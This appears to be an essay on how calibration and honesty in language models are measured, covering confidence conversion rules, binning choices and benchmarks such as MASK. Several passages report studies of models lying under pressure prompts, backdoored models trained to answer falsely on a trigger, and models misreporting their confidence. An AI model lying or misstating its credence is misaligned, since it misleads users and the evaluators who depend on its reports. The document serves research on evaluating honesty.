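If half the answers have no gap between confidence and accuracy and half have a gap of 40 points, the ordinary calibration error is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28. For the same bins, the RMS error is always at least as large as the ordinary error, so evaluators shouldn't compare one with the other.

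The usual RMS program sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stand by their own judgements, puts 50 in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses 40. This method works well when confidences vary, but it can overstate the error when many answers have the same confidence. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.70 on a large number of questions and is right on 70% of them. If all the answers were in one bin, the measured error would be near zero. In bins of 50, each bin's accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the RMS error is about 6.5 points even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With bins of 40, it is about 7.2. Language models repeat a few round numbers so often that this will affect real results.

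The number of options also affects how the conversions compare. Adding six options to the running example, each with a score of 0.05, raises the total from 1.40 to 1.70. The first option's probability falls from 0.643 to 0.529 under proportional rescaling but only from 0.833 to 0.826 under the power rule. If the first option is still right in 70 of 100 questions, the gap between its probability and its accuracy grows from 6 to 17 points under proportional rescaling but stays at about 13 under the power rule. The six low-scoring options are therefore enough to give the power rule the smaller gap.

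Answers at exactly 1.00 need their own bin. If 100 answers at 0.92 are right 99% of the time and 100 answers at 1.00 are right 93% of the time, a shared top bin shows no error, while separate bins each show an error of 7 percentage points. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for this reason. The conversion partly determines which answers fall in that bin, because proportional rescaling lowers a score of 1.00 when the total exceeds one, but the power and odds-ratio rules cannot lower it.

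### Current benchmarks and system cards

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard expert-written questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. The model gives an answer and its confidence in it, from 0% to 100%, and the benchmark reports the RMS calibration error. Even on the multiple-choice questions, the model gives no confidence for the other options, so there is no excess to remove and no conversion.

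When a reply contains no confidence, the judging model enters 100, which can substantially affect the result. Suppose a model states 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, but leaves out the number in a tenth of its replies. Ignoring sampling error, its RMS error is √(0.1 × 0.60²), or 19 points, all of it from the missing numbers. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, and Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions.

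Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard names the judging model, the source of the prompt and the program that computes the RMS error, but it gives the bin size only as the program's default. It ranks models by accuracy, which is a poor guide to calibration. Two neighbouring entries with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% have calibration errors of 20 and 51. The entry just below them, for Sonnet 5.5, lists no calibration error.

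A model can also get a low error on this test by spreading out its confidences. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34, far below the 83 of its predecessor o1, but random confidences for o3's answers had an error of 36. On GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, asking o3 to explain its confidence cut its error from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy stayed at about 97%. Changing the prompt therefore mattered as much there as the choice of conversion does in the running example.

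In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. They asked each model to state its confidence in its best guess, and they separately used the frequency of its most common answer in 100 samples at temperature 1 as its confidence. Every model they tested overstated its confidence by the first method, including o1-preview, whose answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy by the second.

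Neither method rescales anything over a list of options, but the second involves a hidden choice because it groups answers by matching their text. Two spellings of the same answer may be counted separately, which gives each a lower frequency than the two would have combined.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* turned SimpleQA questions into four-option ones, with wrong answers written by another model, and fitted a temperature on 1,000 of them. It chose the temperature with the lowest calibration error, not the lowest log loss, so the fit depends on how the scores are binned. Its results and those of Wei and colleagues describe different scores on different tasks, although both use questions from SimpleQA.

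Measured calibration also depends on how an evaluation treats refusals. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adapts the SimpleQA prompt and reports that models state high confidence in wrong answers but almost always state near-zero confidence when they decline to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 70 right, and declines another 100 with a confidence of zero. The calibration error is 20 percentage points if the refusals are left out, but 10 if they are counted as wrong answers, because zero confidence in an answer marked wrong adds no error.

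The next table sets out how clearly these evaluations describe their methods.

| Evaluation | Score | Conversion | Bins | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Stated confidence in the answer | None | Equal counts, RMS error | Leaderboard gives the bin size only as a default |
| Wei and colleagues, first method | Stated confidence in the answer | None | 15 of equal width | Prompt and bins printed |
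| Wei and colleagues, second method | Answer frequency | None | 30 of equal counts | Sample size and bins printed |
| Michael and colleagues | Stated distribution | Proportional | 10 of equal width, plus one for 1.0 | Formula printed, but bin edges ambiguous |
| *TCSAlgBench* | Stated confidence in the proof | None | 40 answers each, RMS error | Formula and settings printed |

The fourth row is ambiguous because the formula for the bins puts a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin below 0.9, while the text and the charts put it in the bin above. When confidences are rounded, many answers lie on a bin edge. Michael and colleagues report other choices that evaluators often leave out. They gave partial credit when options tied for the highest probability and dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe".

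"Calibration error" doesn't always refer to the same quantity. *GRACE* (2025), which reveals clues one at a time and compares models with people, counts a model as perfectly calibrated only if it is always right, fully confident and faster than the humans, so a model that states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time would not qualify.

AI companies publish system cards when they release models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes factual honesty in terms of the models' behaviour. On questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net accuracy was slightly lower. These results involve no stated probabilities, so they need no conversion, but they can't show whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.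 Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also uses "calibration" in a sense unrelated to probabilities, to mean how well the model judges its engagement with potentially harmful requests.

### What to publish

Most of these problems would do little harm if evaluators published enough for readers to redo the calculation:

1. **The raw scores and their sum for each question.** Readers can then apply another conversion themselves. The sums also show how much the choice could matter, since the rules nearly agree when the total is close to one.
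2. **The score and the conversion, by name and formula.** *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) is a good model. It compares stated confidence, agreement among samples, the geometric mean of token probabilities and P(True), and defines each one. The description should also cover refusals, missing numbers, ties, zeros and replies of exactly 1.0, along with the bins. For a fitted conversion, it should name the questions used and the quantity minimized.
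3. **Accuracy and a proper score beside the calibration error.** Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, a method for fine-tuning models, report log loss and accuracy as well as expected calibration error, so readers can check that the calibration gain didn't come at the expense of the forecasts. A baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, or a random one, helps to interpret all three.
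4. **Results under at least two conversions.** For separate confidences with an excess, proportional rescaling and the power rule are a useful pair, because they give the lowest and highest probabilities for the favourite among the four rules compared here.

For the 100 questions with 70 right, such a summary would give an average total of 1.40 and an accuracy of 70%. Under proportional rescaling, the model is underconfident by 6 points, with a log loss of 0.89. Under the power rule, it is overconfident by 13 points, with a log loss of 0.96. An evaluator could conclude that the raw 0.90 is too high, but not that the model is overconfident once its scores are rescaled to sum to one.

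## What the choice changes in honesty evaluations

A calibration test compares a model's output with how often it is right, while an honesty test compares the output with what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates honesty from accuracy. It counts a model as inaccurate when it believes something false, and as lying when it states something it doesn't believe, intending the listener to accept it. A model that repeats a common misconception it believes is therefore honest but inaccurate, whereas one that knows a product's defect rate and gives a customer a lower figure is accurate but dishonest.

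Stated confidence can also fail in two separate ways. In each row of this table, a model gives users the same stated confidence on many questions.

| Credence | Stated confidence | Share right | Honest | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | 90% | 70% | yes | no |
| 0.90 | 70% | 70% | no | yes |
| 0.70 | 90% | 70% | no | no |

The second and fourth models both say 90% and are right 70% of the time. Only their credences differ, so an honesty test needs an estimate of the credence. When the evidence is a set of scores, converting them into probabilities gives that estimate. The test doesn't apply to a model without credences, which is how Hofweber and colleagues describe base models.

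### One statement, two verdicts

Suppose the model in the running example tells a user that it is 90% sure of option A. An evaluator has the model's separate confidences in the four options, 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and counts any overstatement of more than 10 percentage points as dishonest. Proportional rescaling gives A a credence of 0.64, so the model has overstated its confidence by 26 points and fails. The power rule gives 0.83, a gap of 7 points, so the model passes. The gap is 16 points under Shin's rule and 12 under the odds-ratio rule, so the model fails under both, but with a threshold of 15 points it would pass under the odds-ratio rule.

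The power rule is more lenient on some statements and stricter on others. Suppose the model also tells other users that it is 30% sure of B, 15% sure of C and 5% sure of D. Under proportional rescaling, only the statement about A is more than 10 points too high. Under the power rule, the statement about A passes, but those about B and C are too high by 18 and 11 points. The overstatements add up to 40 points under either rule, so the choice of rule changes only how those points are divided among the statements.

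Adding options to the list can also change the evaluation's conclusion. With six more options scored at 0.05 each, the gap grows to 37 points under proportional rescaling, even though the model's output about A is unchanged. The gap stays at 7 points under the power rule.

The raw score for A was 0.90, so the model gave the evaluator and the user the same number, and the whole gap comes from the conversion. The evaluator could reply that mentioning A inflated both numbers, and the user may indeed have heard more confidence than the model had. But a distortion that affects every report equally looks more like a bias than a lie. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* points to another innocent explanation, that a model may fail to read out its own internal signals. Under the definition Ren and colleagues use, a gap is a lie only if the model also meant to mislead.

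### Errors that each conversion invites

After post-training, a model with a credence of 0.70 in A may give the letter A a probability of 0.99, because it has learned to name its best guess. An evaluator who treats that token probability as the model's credence will find an understatement of 29 points if the model reports 70% confidence to a user. If the model reports 95%, the evaluator will judge it almost perfectly honest, although it has exaggerated by 25 points.

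In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that models stated, from 0 to 10, with the softmax probability of the option they chose. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Within a given task, model and prompt, the average correlation across questions was only 0.135. The average distance between the two measures was 0.271 for instruction-tuned models and 0.241 for base models. The researchers don't treat token probabilities as the truth, and they found that those of instruction-tuned models often bunch near one. An evaluator who treated the distance as dishonesty would nonetheless conclude that instruction tuning makes models less honest.

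*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token-probability confidence. In the worst cases, stated confidence was high even though accuracy was low and token probabilities were widely spread. These cases are better candidates for real exaggeration because post-training usually concentrates token probabilities rather than spreading them.

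**Corrections that remove base rates.** In the earlier example of a patient with a cough, rescaling the raw probabilities gave "a cold" 0.96, but dividing by the probabilities after a neutral prompt reduced it to 0.33. Judged by the corrected figure, a model that sincerely reports 96% confidence in a cold would seem to overstate its confidence by 63 points and to conceal that it thought tuberculosis more likely. This happens because the correction removes the effect of colds being common, which is a good reason for the model's confidence.

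**Stated distributions.** If an evaluator judges a model's other statements against its stated distribution, the model has chosen what to say on both sides of the comparison. A model with a credence of 0.75 will pass if it says 90% in both places. Kumaran gives a reason to expect such shared distortions. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with letter probabilities, and the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was right. A stated distribution may therefore partly measure commitment to an answer, which a dishonest model can also have.

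Stated numbers also vary with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two model families to rate fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. The 7-point gap under the power rule is within that range, so rewording the question could produce it.

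Converting scores with a map fitted to outcomes turns an honesty test into a calibration test. The second model in the table of four sincerely believes its answers but is often mistaken, so the map would convert its stated 90% to 70%, and the evaluator would accuse it of exaggerating by 20 points. The third model conceals its credence of 0.90 by stating 70%, but it would pass because 70% of its answers are right.

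*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* shows how easy it is to confuse predicting correctness with revealing what a model knows, since its title describes a probe trained to do the first as doing the second. The probe was better calibrated than the main forecasting model's stated numbers, but it separated right from wrong forecasts no better (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). Its advantage was therefore only in how its scores were scaled, and Platt scaling the stated numbers might have achieved the same without looking inside the model. On two GLM models, the probes did separate right from wrong forecasts better than the stated numbers, by about 0.10 and 0.09 in AUROC. For the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, this advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had given away the answer. Even a clear advantage in separating right from wrong forecasts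 wouldn't show that a model was hiding a belief.

### How honesty benchmarks establish belief

The main honesty benchmarks avoid these problems because they don't estimate a credence. MASK contains 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable factual claim. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims adds two indirect questions. A second model records the answer asserted in each reply. The tested model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts a belief it states consistently. If its neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, it has "no belief" and can't be counted as lying. Evasive answers don't count as lies either.

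Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Among the ten leading models they highlight, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across model families, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The method has some error. Its automated verdicts agreed with verdicts based on human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its answers had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

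The "no belief" category avoids unfairly counting a model as lying when it has no belief to contradict, but it also makes weak models look better. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was openly honest in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude. When the researchers excluded cases without a belief, larger models still scored as less honest, but the correlation between size and dishonesty was weaker.

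*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar definition. A model's "default belief" is what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, which the researchers check with five replies at temperature 1. They also discard questions that the model gets wrong. This suits their goal of testing whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. But it removes every sincere mistake, so the remaining questions can't show whether a detector confuses falsehood with dishonesty.

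Repeating a question shows which answer the model favours, but not how strongly. A model that always gives its favoured answer will give five identical replies whether its credence is 0.55 or 0.99. If each reply were instead an independent draw with a 90% chance of A, all five would agree 59% of the time. With a 70% chance, they would agree 17% of the time, so checking for agreement would favour strong beliefs.

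### Comparing wording with internal confidence

Research on *faithful uncertainty* deals with degrees of confidence directly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty in which a model's wording matches its own uncertainty, whether or not its answer is correct. On this view, a wrong answer that the model gives confidently and would give again is an "honest mistake" that only more knowledge can fix.

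The measurement has two parts. The evaluator estimates the model's confidence in an assertion A by collecting k more replies and counting the share that don't contradict it. A judge, usually another language model, then estimates the *decisiveness* of the wording, which is the probability a reader would assign to A from the language alone. For a reply with N assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|

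If a model gives answer A with a stated confidence of 90% and 80% of its other replies agree, its faithfulness is 0.90. Because most models are confident most of the time, Yona and colleagues average the score evenly over levels of confidence. A model whose answers always sound certain then scores about 0.5, because the gap between stated certainty and actual confidence averages one half over confidences from 0 to 1. They report typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

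*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 16 models on ten question sets, with 1,000 questions from each. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and often sounded certain even when their replies conflicted. With the best simple prompt for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Faithfulness was usually only weakly related to calibration. In one small Tulu model, faithfulness was higher on the question sets where calibration was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between faithfulness and calibration error.

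The same study shows how much a verdict can depend on the confidence measure. Liu and colleagues recalculated faithfulness after applying three calibration methods. SAR estimates confidence from token probabilities while giving less weight to irrelevant words. FaR prompts the model to list facts and reflect on them before it gives a confidence. These are the scores on MMLU:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
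|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAR | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| FaR | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration methods can harm faithfulness. However, SAR's low scores probably reflect a different scale of confidence more than a loss of honesty, because SAR calculates confidence and doesn't change how a model words its answers. SAR scores 0.10 to 0.15, while ignoring confidence altogether would score about 0.5.

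The researchers chose agreement among replies as their main measure partly because the alternatives they tried matched the models' wording poorly. Choosing a measure for its agreement with the wording tends to make models look more faithful, so their finding that models are unfaithful probably holds. The exact scores are less reliable because the researchers obtained the additional replies by beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. The share of replies that agree therefore isn't the probability that the model would give the same answer again.

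A problem with random sampling is that the agreement between stated confidence and token probability depends on the temperature. In the toy case from the start, a stated confidence of 90% in the top token would be too high by 45 points at a temperature of 2, 26 points at 1, and 3 points at 0.5.

The choice of measure also affects training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) aims at honesty by training on hedges derived from the model's own sampled confidence, while methods such as RLCR aim at calibration by rewarding confidence that matches outcomes. If the sampled confidence is a poor estimate of the model's credence, however, training on those hedges teaches the model to misreport its credence.

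### Consistency under pressure

The success of MASK suggests an objection to calibrating probabilities at all. If honesty means saying the same thing with and without an incentive to lie, an evaluator can compare the two answers without knowing the model's exact credence. This is a good argument when the answers are plain assertions. If a model says A whenever it is asked neutrally and B when a client would prefer B, it doesn't matter whether its credence in A was 0.64 or 0.83.

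The approach also works to some extent with degrees of confidence. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models answer questions from MASK and two other deception benchmarks. With each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer (commitment). Another model read the reasoning and flagged deceptive answers. For Qwen3 32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, when nobody had asked for falsehoods, average commitment exceeded average belief in every group of deceptive answers and in no group of honest ones. Low belief alone identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. When shown the answers outside the original conversation, the models still gave the deceptive ones a lower average belief (0.16 to 0.56) than the others (0.77 to 0.81).

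Comparisons like these still can't detect a model that misreports consistently. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. With a female name as the trigger, versions of Gemma and Qwen rated their belief in their own false answers at 0.84 and 0.87. They may have believed the answers whenever the trigger appeared, or they may have been lying about their beliefs too.

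Claims made with a degree of confidence raise the same problem in everyday use. Suppose a model has a credence of 75% but tells everyone 90%, with or without pressure. A consistency test would not detect this, but a patient choosing an operation or an investor placing a bet would be misled by 15 percentage points. The supporters of exact credences are right that only an estimate of the credence can expose the gap. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the model's choices between bets, because one based on its usual reports would contain the same exaggeration.

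### Verdicts that survive every conversion

In the running example, the proportional, Shin, odds-ratio and power rules all keep the options in the order of their scores and give A more than half the probability. Some verdicts are therefore the same under all four rules: telling a user "B is the most likely answer" contradicts the model's scores, and telling them "A is probably right" agrees with the scores. Corrections for base rates or answer letters can change the order, so these verdicts may not hold once such a correction is applied.

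Numerical claims have a clear verdict only in part of the range. The four rules give A a credence between 0.643 and 0.833. With a tolerance of 10 points in either direction:

| What the model tells the user about A | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 54% | too low under all four rules |
| 54% to 73% | depends on the rule |
| 73% to 74% | acceptable under all four rules |
| 74% to 93% | depends on the rule |
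| Above 93% | too high under all four rules |

The four rules give different results for the model's statement that it was 90% sure. The range of stated confidence that all four count as honest is only about one point wide because the scores have such a large excess. With a small excess, all four would give the same result for most statements.

The total overstatement of 40 points also doesn't depend on the rule. If a model tells users 90%, 30%, 15% and 5% for four options of which exactly one is right, the figures sum to 140%, so no coherent set of credences can match them all. The model may instead have incoherent beliefs and report them faithfully. Hess and Levine suggest that when estimates of a model's beliefs are far from coherent, the model may have no belief about those claims. When the excess is large, an evaluator could give no verdict, as MASK does when a model's answers conflict.

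Changes in a model's stated probabilities are often more informative than the probabilities themselves. If a model tells one user 70% and another 95% about the same option, with no new evidence or reasoning in between, at least one statement misreports its credence, whatever that credence is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested whether a model's written reasoning was honest about its evidence by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five points, and in 107 of these the reasoning showed no corresponding change. The internal probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Recalibrating the probe with any increasing function could change the size of its movements but not their direction.

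Temperature and Platt scaling also preserve the ranking of single confidences, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. Kumaran's finding about commitment would therefore hold after either kind of scaling, as would the AUROC figures for reported belief in the study by Asad and colleagues. A ranking can show that low reported belief tends to accompany deception, but an evaluator who wants to accuse a model of deception in one statement still has to choose a threshold.
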